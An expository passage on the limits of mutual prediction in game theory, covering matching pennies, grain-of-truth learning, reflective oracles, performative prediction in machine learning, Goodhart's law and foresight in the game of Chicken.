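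Step 3 works only if the random amounts are small compared with the value of winning one round. To a more patient player, one round is a smaller part of the whole game, so λ has to be smaller.

### What the theorem leaves possible

Someone watching Even and Odd may still see regular averages. Suppose each player counts how often the other has shown heads, assumes that this frequency will continue, and shows whichever side does best against it. Economists call this rule fictitious play. Foster and Young note that in games like matching pennies it brings the long-run frequencies to the equilibrium mix. But instead of randomising, each player shows the same side in runs that grow longer as the record of past play grows. Each ends up forecasting close to fifty-fifty, even though the other is certain which side to show.

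Even could also be right about people like Odd and wrong about her. Suppose he correctly works out that half of the people who would have played as she has so far will show heads today. If Odd is certain to show tails, his forecast of her move is bad, although he could not have made a better one from the public record. Such forecasts are good enough for an insurer because it has many customers, but Even has only one opponent.

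The theorem also requires only one of the two players to fail to predict the other. Suppose Odd is permanently convinced that Even tosses a fair coin every day. With the tastes given above, she does best against a fair coin by showing tails, so she shows tails every day. Even soon learns this and wins every round. Odd is still rational in Foster and Young's sense, because she does what is best given her beliefs. Their result limits how well two players can predict *each other*, but a player who learns well can still predict and beat one who learns badly.

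More reasoning power would not let both players succeed, because the theorem already covers every way of learning from the record. The players see only each other's actions. If they could also see what each treat was worth to the other, they could both succeed by working out the equilibrium probabilities and expecting each other to follow them.

Less exact optimisation would also help players predict each other. If both players tossed fair coins and expected the other to do so, their forecasts would be perfect. Odd could gain an average of 7.5 cents a day by showing tails every time instead, in a game for treats worth about a dollar. The theorem applies only to players who would change their behaviour for the smallest fraction of a cent, so it doesn't cover people who ignore such sums.

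### The grain of truth

Eight years earlier, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). Their players start with beliefs about which strategies the others might be using, and update them by Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to strategies that predicted the play so far. The starting beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using. Kalai and Lehrer proved that in this case the players learn to predict each other with probability one, and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

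Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, explains why it is possible to learn the behaviour of someone who is also learning. An opponent who keeps changing her mind in response to events can still be following a single strategy, and the player only has to learn that strategy.

A tiny grain of truth is enough for Even to learn to predict Odd. Suppose he gives a probability of 1% to the strategy she is really using. He must then give any course of play at least 1% of its true probability. Each bad forecast lowers the ratio of his probability to the true one on average, and the ratio can't fall below 1%, so he can't make many bad forecasts. By a standard calculation, the squared errors in his forecast probabilities, added up over an endless game, come to at most ½ ln 100 on average, or about 2.3. If he had given her strategy only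 one chance in a million, the limit would be about 6.9. In Foster and Young's game, by contrast, at least one player's errors add up without limit.

Therefore, in Foster and Young's game, at least one player's beliefs lack a grain of truth for almost every draw of the payoffs. Odd's payoffs can lie anywhere in a continuous range. If Even spreads his belief smoothly over that range, he gives zero probability to her exact payoffs, and he may also give zero probability to the exact strategy that follows from them.

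John Nachbar argued in 1997 that the difficulty is more general. Suppose Even and Odd are short-sighted, and each believes that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability, which they estimate from the record. Each day, Even's estimate makes one side at least slightly better than the other, so he shows that side for certain. His choice changes with the record, but Odd believes that his probability of showing heads is fixed. Even is wrong about Odd in the same way. They could widen their beliefs to include players who respond to the record, but that would change their best responses, which might then fall outside the wider beliefs. Nachbar found it hard to identify any plausible family of beliefs that avoids this problem in such games.

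Some small families of strategies avoid this problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both would rather that both cooperated. Suppose they play it repeatedly, and each considers only strategies that cooperate until a certain day or until the other defects, and then defect for ever, including the strategy that never defects first. The best response to any belief about these strategies is another strategy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating for ever or defecting for ever. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that this breaks down if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, because the best response may then be a strategy that neither had considered.

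### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues wanted a large family of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about which of those strategies an opponent is using. The obvious candidate, every strategy that a computer program could carry out, has a problem. If Even and Odd each try to predict the other by running the other's program, Even's program has to simulate Odd's program simulating Even's, and so on, and neither program ever finishes.

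A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that ends this regress. A program can ask it whether another program will output 1 with a probability above some number *p*. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below. The program being asked about can also consult the oracle, so players can use it to reason about opponents who are reasoning about them. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the idea in 2015.

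Such a device avoids contradiction by sometimes answering at random, just as randomness removes the contradiction in matching pennies. Imagine a program that asks the oracle whether it is itself more likely than not to output 1, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so either answer is wrong. But the definition lets the oracle answer at random when the true probability is exactly *p*, which is one half here. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the true probability is exactly one half and a random answer is allowed.

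Leike and colleagues chose the family of all strategies that a program can carry out using random numbers and one particular reflective oracle. Some programs never produce an output, so the oracle fills in their missing probabilities. As a result, a program with the oracle can also produce a forecast that averages over the whole family.

A best response to that forecast also belongs to the family. Suppose Even wants to know whether heads or tails has the higher expected value, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Calculating both values to more and more decimal places would eventually reveal any difference, but it could never prove that they were equal, so he might go on calculating for ever. Instead, he can write a program that outputs 1 with probability

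½ × (value of heads − value of tails + 1)

and ask the oracle whether this is above one half. The oracle answers yes if heads is better and no if tails is better. If they are equally good, it may answer at random, and Even then randomises by following its answer. Since a program that consults the oracle can do all this, players who give every strategy in the family some probability have a grain of truth about one another.

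No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one such oracle is *limit-computable*. A program can produce a series of answers that converges on the right one, but nobody can tell from the series when it is close enough. Their program lists all possible questions. At stage *k* it makes a table of answers to the first *k* questions, rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ, so at stage three the table has three answers in eighths. It checks that the answers are consistent by running the programs they concern for *k* steps. It then extends the table if it can find a consistent extension, and otherwise goes back and changes earlier answers. Every answer eventually settles down, but at any stage a later contradiction may still force a change.

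### What the players learn with an oracle

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) extended and corrected this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. The 2016 paper had concentrated on players who don't know what game they are in, and had not fully proved that its family met Kalai and Lehrer's condition. Wyeth and colleagues supplied that proof. If the players know the game they are repeating, and their beliefs cover the whole family, then for any margin of error, their play eventually stays within that margin of a Nash equilibrium. In one-dollar matching pennies, players who care little about the future eventually choose each side with a probability close to one half, without being told to randomise.

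If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth isn't enough. Leike and colleagues give an example in which Even and Odd don't know that they are playing matching pennies. Even repeats heads, heads, tails forever and Odd always shows heads, so Even wins two thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round by changing what they do, but each began almost certain that departing from their routine would mean getting nothing ever again, so neither tries it. Given that belief, not experimenting is rational, even though a single experiment would provide the information they lack.

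Thompson sampling solves this problem. A player picks a hypothesis about the world at random, favouring the more probable ones, acts for a time as if it were true, and then picks again. The player therefore sometimes tries actions that seem unwise, and learns from the results. If all the players do this, the probability that each is playing within any given margin of a best response tends to one.

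Wyeth and colleagues also explain how their result fits with the two impossibility results. Nachbar's theorem assumes, among other things, that every randomised strategy in a family has a deterministic counterpart whose moves the randomised strategy always makes with at least some minimum probability. The oracle's family breaks this assumption because it includes, for example, a strategy that on day *t* does the opposite of what the *t*th program on a list would do. Every deterministic program is on that list, so for each one there is a day when this strategy has no chance of making the same move.

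Foster and Young's theorem concerns payoffs drawn from a continuous range, whereas Wyeth and colleagues consider payoffs that a program can compute, such as 1/3 or 0.4625. There are only as many of these as there are programs, so a random draw from a continuous range has zero chance of producing one. Foster and Young's theorem holds for almost every draw, so computable payoffs can all be exceptions. The exact tie that makes a rational player randomise is also no longer a coincidence, because the players' forecasts depend partly on the probabilities that the oracle fills in for programs that never produce an output. Wyeth and colleagues argue that these probabilities can make heads and tails exactly equal in value.

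Neither kind of payoff realistically describes how much someone likes ice cream, since nobody's liking for it is precise to a million decimal places. The more important difference seems to be that Wyeth's players all consult the same oracle, which makes their forecasts consistent with one another.

### What real agents would need

It is a strong assumption that all players share an oracle, because there are many reflective oracles and they can disagree wherever the definition leaves their answers open. If Even and Odd consulted different ones, each might reason consistently and still mispredict the other. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see how to justify assuming a shared oracle, though they suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. Like a convention, a shared oracle depends on the other players using it too, so a player can't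 get one merely by being more intelligent.

Learning could also take a very long time. Theorists often give each strategy a starting probability that halves with every extra bit in the shortest program for it. The upper limit on the total squared error in the player's predictions then grows by about 0.35 per bit. For an opponent whose strategy needs a one-megabyte program (eight million bits), the limit is about 2.8 million. The actual error might be far smaller, but the guarantee would be of little use to someone who meets the opponent once a day. The calculation also assumes that the player can update beliefs about every possible program, which no real agent can do.

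*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of one agent play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In standard game theory, each should defect because its choice has no effect on the other's. But if each copy expects the other to choose as it does, both do better by cooperating. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence in this way.

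If their beliefs contain a grain of truth, these agents come close to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. This may describe AI agents built from the same underlying model well. But similarity mainly helps agents who gain by making the same choice. In matching pennies, Odd wants to do the opposite of what Even does, so discovering that they think alike doesn't help them coordinate.

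Kang's work is closer to existing AI systems and needs no oracle. Kang argues that agents based on language models behave as if they picked one guess about the opponent's strategy, with likelier guesses picked more often, and responded to that guess, rather than calculating exact best responses. Kang proves that such agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. They need to predict only the course that play actually takes, not what the opponent would have done after moves that nobody made.

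The proof assumes that each agent chooses its guesses from a finite list that includes the opponent's real strategy, and that play eventually reveals this strategy or one that is equivalent for the agent's purposes. For agents that don't know their own payoffs, Kang also assumes a finite list of possible payoff tables that includes the true one. Foster and Young's argument depends on a continuous range of possibilities, which these assumptions remove.

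Kang also excludes games in which every player would do worse by openly settling on any one action than by randomizing. Matching pennies is one such game, because a player who openly settles on heads always loses, while a player who tosses a fair coin wins half the time. So the theorem does not cover the kind of game in which Foster and Young proved that learning fails.

Kang tested the theory with pairs of copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open language model, in five games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a contest between firms running sales promotions. Each match lasted at least 200 rounds, with a 75% chance of continuing after each round from then on. Kang ran 20 matches for each combination of game and reasoning method, and reports that the results agreed with the theory. Agents that predicted only the opponent's next move could reach an equilibrium of the single-round game. Agents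 had to reason about the opponent's whole strategy to sustain cooperation that depended on future rewards and punishments.

Both players in these matches were copies of the same model and reasoned in the same way, and Kang chose the list of strategies to meet the theory's conditions. The experiment therefore tested whether the agents could use a grain of truth they had been given. Two companies building rival pricing agents would have no such list. Each would have to guess which strategies the other's agent might use, and might have good reason to keep its own agent's strategies secret.

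## Predictions that change what they predict

Even and Odd learned about each other only from the coins they showed, and they kept their forecasts private. But many forecasts reach the people they concern. Voters read polls, and a borrower pays more interest when his bank expects him to default. The forecast may change how these people behave, so the forecaster has to predict their reaction to it as well as what they would have done without it.

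### Holmes and Moriarty

Oskar Morgenstern studied this problem long before he helped found game theory, and he illustrated it with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes boards a train from London to Dover, where he can catch a boat to the Continent. Professor Moriarty, who wants to kill him, hires a special train and follows. Holmes's train also stops at Canterbury. If Holmes expects Moriarty to go straight to Dover, he should get off at Canterbury. But if Moriarty expects that and stops at Canterbury too, Holmes should stay on. In the story, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train rush past. Morgenstern pointed out that the two men could go on outguessing each other forever, and that only an arbitrary decision could stop them.

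Like the fugitive choosing between bridges, Holmes should choose at random, and in 1944 Morgenstern and von Neumann calculated the probabilities. They gave Moriarty a payoff of 100 for killing Holmes, −50 if Holmes reaches the Continent, and 0 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover. In equilibrium, Moriarty goes to Dover and Holmes gets off at Canterbury with probability 60% each. They end up in the same place, and Moriarty kills Holmes, with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%.

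In his 1928 thesis, Morgenstern also made the much broader argument that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people can react to a public forecast in a way that makes it false (recounted in Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). But most people who read a forecast don't care whether it comes true. A farmer who reads that wheat will be cheap next year and plants barley instead raises the price of wheat slightly without meaning to. A forecaster who knows how farmers respond can allow for this in the forecast.

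### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

In 1954, two papers showed that at least one public forecast will come true if people's reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in what they do. One was by the American social scientist Herbert Simon, who had learned of the problem from Hayek, and the other was *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani.

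Suppose a pollster announces that a candidate will win a share *p* of the vote. The higher the figure, the more of her supporters decide she doesn't need their votes. Suppose her actual share is therefore 0.66 − 0.2*p*. If he announces 60%, she gets 54%. If he announces 50%, she gets 56%. The only forecast that comes true is 55%, the solution to *p* = 0.66 − 0.2*p*. This is a fixed point, a forecast that stays correct after people react to it.

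On a graph with the announced share of the vote along the bottom and the actual share up the side, correct forecasts lie on the diagonal. The curve showing how the actual share depends on the announced one can't start below the diagonal, because nobody gets less than 0% of the vote, and it can't end above the diagonal, because nobody gets more than 100%. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, so at least one forecast will be correct even after it is announced. For forecasts of several quantities at once, Simon relied on a more general result from topology, called a fixed-point theorem, as did Grunberg and Modigliani.

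The pollster can find the right figure without knowing the formula by polling repeatedly and announcing each result. If he first announces 60%, his next polls show 54%, 55.2% and 54.96%, and the results soon settle at 55%. Each error is a fifth of the last because changing the forecast by one point moves the vote by only a fifth of a point.

It is less clear whether real polls move votes this much. Researchers call a shift towards the leading party a bandwagon effect and a shift towards the trailing party an underdog effect. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published findings conflict on how strong each effect is.

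Voters' reaction to a forecast may also change abruptly. The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, objected that voters care a great deal about who wins, so they may change their minds just as the forecast passes 50%. Suppose a candidate would get 53% of the vote without a forecast, but 6% of the electorate would switch from him to his opponent if a forecast showed him winning. He would then get 47% after any forecast above 50% and 53% after any other, so no forecast would be right. If only 2% would switch, a forecast of 51% would come true. An accurate forecast is impossible only when enough people switch to change the winner.

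*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public prediction unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### A person who wants to defy prediction

Now suppose the subject wants the forecast to be wrong. If the forecaster tells her she will turn left, she turns right, and vice versa, so neither announcement is correct. He could announce a probability instead. Scriven answers that if the forecaster says she will turn left *r*% of the time, she can turn left (100 − *r*)% of the time. But a forecast of 50% would then be correct. To make every forecast wrong, she has to change her behavior abruptly at some threshold, such as by always turning left when the forecast is 50% or less and always turning right when it is higher.

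Scriven argued that such a person can be unpredictable even if the forecaster says nothing. Suppose she knows all the information he has about her, including the general laws he uses, and can do any calculation he can. If his information implies that she will turn left, she can work this out and turn right. So his information either implies something false or implies nothing about which way she will turn. He can still guess, but he has no good reason to be confident.

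She could also choose at random, as Holmes should have done, but with two options she would surprise the forecaster twice as often by copying his forecast and doing the opposite. With ten equally likely options, choosing at random surprises him 90% of the time, so copying his forecast helps her much less. If she can't copy it, she can try to give herself more options. In Scriven's Cold War example, the United States can protect one city with a 75% chance of success but doesn't know which city the Soviet Union will attack. If there are two possible targets, the chance of stopping the attack is 37.5%, half of 75%. If there are five, it falls to 15%.

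Scriven suggested an experiment to test whether she could defy a prediction from a forecaster who knew everything about her. An ordinary forecaster guesses whether she will turn her head left or right and tells her the guess, and she does the opposite. Each guess has a one in two chance of matching what an all-knowing forecaster would have said, so the chance that none of ten guesses matches is 1 in 1,024. If she defies all ten, she can almost certainly defy a correct forecast too.

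Scriven didn't conclude that her choice has no cause. Someone may be able to explain it afterwards. A third person may also be able to predict it, as long as she doesn't know what he knows or doesn't mind proving him right. She can't defy everyone, because if she can only turn left or right and two people make opposite predictions, one will be correct.

### Who finishes calculating first

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson found a gap in this argument. Scriven's forecaster has to be as good as a forecaster can be, or his failure shows only that he was not good enough. He must therefore be able to finish his calculation. The person trying to defy him must be able to finish hers too, or she won't know what he predicted. But how much each has to calculate depends on how much the other does, so it may be impossible for both to finish.

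Suppose he must run through every step of her reasoning, plus ten more, to predict her, and she must run through every step of his, plus ten more, to copy his forecast. If he can manage 1,000 steps and she can manage 500, he finishes and she doesn't, so he predicts her correctly. If the limits are reversed, he can't finish his forecast and has to guess. They can't both finish, because each would need at least ten more steps than the other.

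If the forecaster foresees that the agent will defy his forecast and reverses it, she can copy the reversed forecast too. But letting her calculate for as long as she likes doesn't help Scriven. If the forecaster may do the same, each waits for the other and neither ever stops. Lewis and Richardson also deny that endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

They accept a weaker conclusion. For every forecaster there could be someone he can't predict, and for every such person there could be a better forecaster who can predict her. Scriven had claimed that one person could be unpredictable to every possible forecaster. On their account, more reasoning power relaxes the limit, but only for the side that has more of it. If a forecaster can calculate a thousand times as much as his subject, her attempts to copy his reasoning are unlikely to stop him from predicting her, although she can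 still make her choice unpredictable by tossing a coin.

Computer scientists have proved something similar about programs that guess the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s from the digits so far. Shane Legg's 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* shows that no such program can learn every sequence that a computer can produce. For any predictor, one can write a second program that runs it on the sequence so far and outputs the opposite of its guess, so the predictor gets every digit wrong. Some very simple programs can still learn very complicated sequences. One that always guesses 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that ends in nothing but 0s, however complicated its beginning.

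The same construction shows why stronger predictors must be more complex. If a predictor is 1,000 bits long, and the instructions for doing the opposite of what it predicts take another 100 bits, a program of 1,100 bits can produce a sequence the predictor can't learn. A predictor that can learn every sequence produced by programs of up to a million bits must therefore be roughly a million bits long. Longer and cleverer predictors can learn more sequences, but none can learn them all.

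### What secrecy removes

Secrecy solves the pollster's problem. If he keeps his forecast to himself, nobody reacts to it, so he only has to predict how people would vote without it, and a jump at 50% no longer matters.

A predictor facing someone determined to defy him must also hide the information and methods behind his forecast, or she can work out the forecast herself. He must be careful about acting on the forecast too, because his actions can reveal it. Scriven gives the example of an insurer who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver realises that the company expects another accident and may take more care, which would make the forecast wrong. Scriven therefore advises anyone with useful secret information about an opponent to save it for when the gain is very large, because the opponent may notice its use and adapt.

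Secrecy doesn't help Moriarty if Holmes tosses a coin, because Holmes doesn't need to know Moriarty's forecast. Legg's theorem also holds for a secret predictor, since the sequence that defeats it exists whether or not anyone knows about the predictor. But an opponent without a copy of the predictor's program would be very unlikely to produce that sequence, so in practice secrecy removes most of the risk of being defeated this way.

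Keeping a forecast secret does least to stop it from changing the outcome when others use it to make decisions. A borrower who has never heard of his risk score still pays the interest rate the bank sets because of it.

### Policies and targets

Governments make forecasts of this kind when they choose policies. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas criticised his colleagues for using statistical patterns from the past to predict the effects of new policies. Those patterns depend partly on what people expect the government to do, so a new policy changes people's expectations and may change the patterns too. Perdomo regards the problem Lucas described as another form of the one that Morgenstern and Simon studied.

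The standard example is inflation and unemployment. Suppose firms hire more workers when prices rise faster than expected, so that unemployment is 5% minus half of any unexpected inflation. As long as everyone expects 2% inflation, an economist will find that unemployment is 5% when inflation is 2% and 3% when inflation is 6%. The government might then decide to accept 6% inflation in exchange for lower unemployment. But once people expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5% and inflation stays at 6%. The old data correctly described how people responded to unexpected inflation, but the economist couldn't use them to predict what would happen once people expected it.

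More data from the old period would not help this economist. She would do better to model what firms and workers want and how they form expectations, then work out how they would respond to the new policy. This takes intelligence, but also knowledge of people's aims, which she can only partly infer from what they did under the old policy.

The British economist Charles Goodhart had made a related point about monetary policy in 1975. He observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when the authorities try to use it for control. People now apply this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to any measure used as a target. Suppose one visitor in fifty clicks on an advertisement, so that 1,000 clicks mean about 50,000 visitors. If advertisers start paying ten cents a click, a dishonest website can earn $100 by having a program click 1,000 times. The number of clicks is then a poor guide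 to the number of visitors. According to Adam Elkus in The New Atlantis, fake users and fake clicks have become common.

Elkus also mentions Uber and Lyft drivers who worked together to trigger surge pricing, the higher fares that the companies' software sets when there are too few drivers for the number of passengers. If enough drivers near an airport switch off their apps at the same time, the software detects a shortage and raises the fare, and the drivers can then switch back on and collect it. The drivers only need to know what makes the software raise fares and to trust one another to stay offline until it does. They can do this without being more intelligent than the engineers who designed the software.

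Elkus takes such cases as evidence that people can confound machines that manage them. He gives no figures for how much the drivers gained or how long the trick worked, so the example shows only that people can do this. A company can look for groups of drivers who log out together, and the drivers can respond by staggering their logouts. A cleverer measurer has a more lasting advantage if it can find a measure that is hard to fake. For example, an advertiser who pays for sales instead of clicks makes cheating much harder, because a fake customer has to spend real money.

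### Models that learn from their own effects

In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought these problems into the theory of machine learning with *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Their main example is a bank that charges higher interest to people it thinks are likely to default, when the higher interest itself makes them more likely to default.

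Companies usually deal with changing behaviour by retraining their models on the latest data. Suppose 12% of a group of borrowers would default at the bank's lowest interest rate, and each extra percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest rate enough to increase defaults by 0.4 points. A model trained on old loans at the lowest interest rate predicts 12%, but the bank then charges more and 16.8% default. After retraining, the model predicts 16.8%, and 18.7% default. With further retraining, the forecasts settle at 20%, where they match the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it helps to create would leave it unchanged. At that point, eight in every hundred borrowers default only because the prediction led the bank to charge them more.

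Retraining worked here because the reaction was weak. The general condition that Perdomo and colleagues prove is ε < γ/β, where the three numbers mean the following:

- ε is how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit.
- β limits how strongly a shift in the data, or in the model, can change the direction in which training pushes the model.
- γ is how sharply the training error curves upwards around the best model, which keeps the model from moving far when the data shift.

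For a model that predicts a single number and is trained on squared error, β and γ are equal, so ε must be below 1. In the loan example, ε is 0.4, and each round of retraining reduces the distance from the stable point to 40% of what it was.

If people react too strongly to a forecast, retraining may never settle, even when a correct forecast exists. Suppose the police assign patrols to a district according to how many burglaries they predict there, and the district averages 30 burglaries a month minus 1.5 for each one predicted. A forecast of 12 would be correct. But if the police start by predicting 10, there are 15 burglaries. They then predict 15 and there are 7.5, so they predict 7.5 and there are nearly 19. The forecasts swing further and further from 12. If a person always does the opposite of what is predicted, retraining alternates forever between predicting that they will act (1)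 and that they won't (0).

A cautious forecaster can often avoid these swings. If the police move their forecast only halfway towards the latest figure each month, it goes from 10 to 12.5, then 11.9, then 12.03. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, describes a similar method that slows retraining by penalising large changes to the model. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) trained models on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one, and proved that this reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems. In the burglary example, averaging the last two months' figures also makes the forecasts settle, though more slowly.

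A company can use these results to decide how to retrain its model if it knows roughly how strongly people will react. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory in a simulation that used real credit records, but they had to assume how applicants would change details such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) contrasts the two main ways to make such assumptions. Some researchers model what people want and how hard it is for them to adapt, while performative prediction assumes only that their behaviour shifts smoothly when the model changes. The second approach requires less knowledge of people's aims, but it fails when a small change in the model causes a large change in behaviour.

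### Accurate forecasts that say almost nothing

Jumps are common because institutions often act when a forecast crosses a threshold. School counsellors, for instance, may give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of success is below a fixed level. Perdomo showed in 2025 that a forecaster can handle such jumps by randomising. His method works however sudden the reaction is, as long as the outcomes stay within known limits. It chooses each forecast based on its past errors in similar cases. If its forecasts have tended to be too low at one level and too high at another, it picks a level in between where these errors cancel. After many rounds, it draws one of its past forecasting rules at random for each new case. The average error after *n* observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many observations.

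This works even for the woman who always does the opposite, if she faces the choice many times and sees each forecast before she acts. The forecaster can randomly announce either a 50% or a 50.1% chance that she will turn left. She turns left after the first and right after the second. Over many rounds she turns left about half the time, which matches his average forecast. But anyone who separates the rounds by announcement can see that she always turns left after one and never after the other. His forecasts are no more useful than saying that she might go either way.

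Perdomo gives a milder example to show how little such accuracy can be worth. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability *p* for an event, and the announcement makes the true probability one percentage point higher than *p* if *p* is 50% or less, and one point lower if *p* is above 50%. No single forecast is exactly right. Mixing forecasts of 50% and very slightly more is right on average, but these are about the least informative forecasts he could choose, because the event is then a coin toss and his squared error is about 0.25 each time. If he always announced 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time, and his average squared error would be 0.01.

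Retraining can lead to an equally bad result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs cases in which retraining settles on the model with the largest error of any model, when each model is judged on the outcomes it brings about. A company that checked such a model only against current data would see no reason to change it.

### When forecasting becomes control

A forecaster who can change people's behaviour has some control over them, and may find it easier to change what happens than to predict it better. In the loan example, the stable forecast of 20% has an average squared error of 0.16. If the model predicted no risk, the bank would charge its lowest rate and only 12% of borrowers would default. The prediction would be 12 points too low, but its average squared error would fall to 0.12 because there would be fewer defaults. Borrowers would also benefit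 in this case, but if they reacted differently to the predictions, a model could reduce its error by causing defaults that were easy to predict.

The pollster has a similar choice. His forecast comes true only if he announces 55%, and the candidate then wins. He can make her lose by announcing 90%, because so many of her supporters then relax that she gets only 48%, but this makes his forecast wrong. Even announcing 100% would lower her share only to 46%. He can influence the vote only while people believe him, and after a few such errors they would probably start to ignore his polls.

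Sometimes a forecaster can choose between outcomes and be right either way. If a trusted analyst says a bank will fail, its customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. If she says it is safe, they may leave their money there, allowing it to survive. Either forecast would be correct, so her accuracy record wouldn't show that she decided the outcome. Knowing more about the bank isn't enough for her to choose a forecast, since she also has to judge which outcome is better.

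The control a forecaster gains depends heavily on how many people act on the forecast. A navigation app with a hundred users can send them all down a side street without affecting traffic, but an app that most drivers use can cause a jam there. A better algorithm may attract users, but a mediocre one with millions of users can move more traffic than a brilliant one with a hundred. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) discusses a measure of this influence, called performative power, and suggests that it could help in antitrust investigations of large platforms. The paper also covers how users can gain influence over an algorithm by acting together, as the drivers did when they switched off their apps to raise the fare.

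## When reading an opponent better helps, and when it harms

A forecast can go wrong because people hear it and react. In some games, being able to predict an opponent makes a player do worse, even if all her predictions are correct and she keeps them secret. The same ability helps a lot in other games. In poker, a program can beat professionals without trying to work out how they think.

### Chicken against someone who sees ahead

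In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and each can swerve or drive on. Rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst):

- If both swerve, each gets 3.
- If only one swerves, he gets 2 and the other gets 4.
- If neither swerves, they crash and each gets 1.

Suppose Anna always foresees what Ben will do, and Ben knows this. If he swerves, she will drive on, which leaves him with 2. If he drives on, she will swerve, because 2 is better for her than 1. So he drives on and gets 4, and she gets 2. The political scientist Steven Brams used this game in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* to study how an all-knowing being would fare against an ordinary person.

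Treating the ranks as payoffs gives a rough idea of what foresight is worth. If neither driver has foresight, there is an equilibrium in which each drives on half the time and gets 2.5 on average. If Anna has foresight and Ben doesn't know, he goes on choosing at random. She gets 4 when he swerves and 2 when he drives on, an average of 3, which is half a point more than she would get without foresight. Once he finds out, she gets 2, which is half a point less than she would get without it.

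The harm depends on three conditions. Ben must know about Anna's foresight, Anna must be unable to commit to driving on before he decides, and they must play only once. If they played many rounds and could survive the crashes, she could refuse to swerve until he stopped driving on, giving up one point a round.

Her foresight doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose she guesses Ben's choice correctly with probability *p* and acts on her guess. On average, driving on gives him 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and swerving gives him 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so he should drive on whenever *p* is above one half. A deadlier crash raises this threshold. If the crash is worth −10 to him instead of 1, the threshold is about 87%.

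There are 78 different games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes without ties. According to Brams, six of them, including Chicken, have this problem. In two others, known foresight keeps both players from an outcome both would prefer.

A perfect predictor is in the same position as someone who moves second. The forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses a game that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011 and the AI researchers Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein later retold. A person and a program that can fully simulate her each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives that many dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The person writes 9 because she expects the program to foresee it, and the program then does best by writing 1. A reader of the post points out that the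 result would be the same if she had shown her number and left the room. Perfect prediction therefore helps in matching pennies, where moving second wins every round, but harms the predictor in Chicken and the number game, where it is better to move first.

### Letting the players change their minds

Brams thought changing the rules could resolve the paradox. In his theory of moves, the players start from some outcome and take turns to switch or stay, until one of them stays or they return to where they began. Only the final outcome counts, and both players think ahead.

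Suppose Ben is driving on and Anna has swerved, so he has 4 and she has 2. If she switches to driving on, they both get 1. Ben then does better to swerve, which gives him 2 and her 4. He can foresee this, so he would rather swerve before she moves, which gives them 3 each. Neither then has a reason to move again. If Anna drove on, hoping for 4, Ben would drive on too, and she would have to swerve and end up with 2. The textbook chapter *Theory of Moves* finds that play starting with one driver ahead ends either in compromise or with the other driver ahead, depending on who moves first. Either outcome would be better for Anna than the 2 her foresight got her.

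This works only if the players can enter the worst outcome and leave it again, and real drivers can't swerve after they have crashed. The chapter warns that if "disaster" means nuclear war, there may be nobody left to make the next move. The analysis does fit a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which grew very dangerous before the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles and the United States promised not to invade Cuba.

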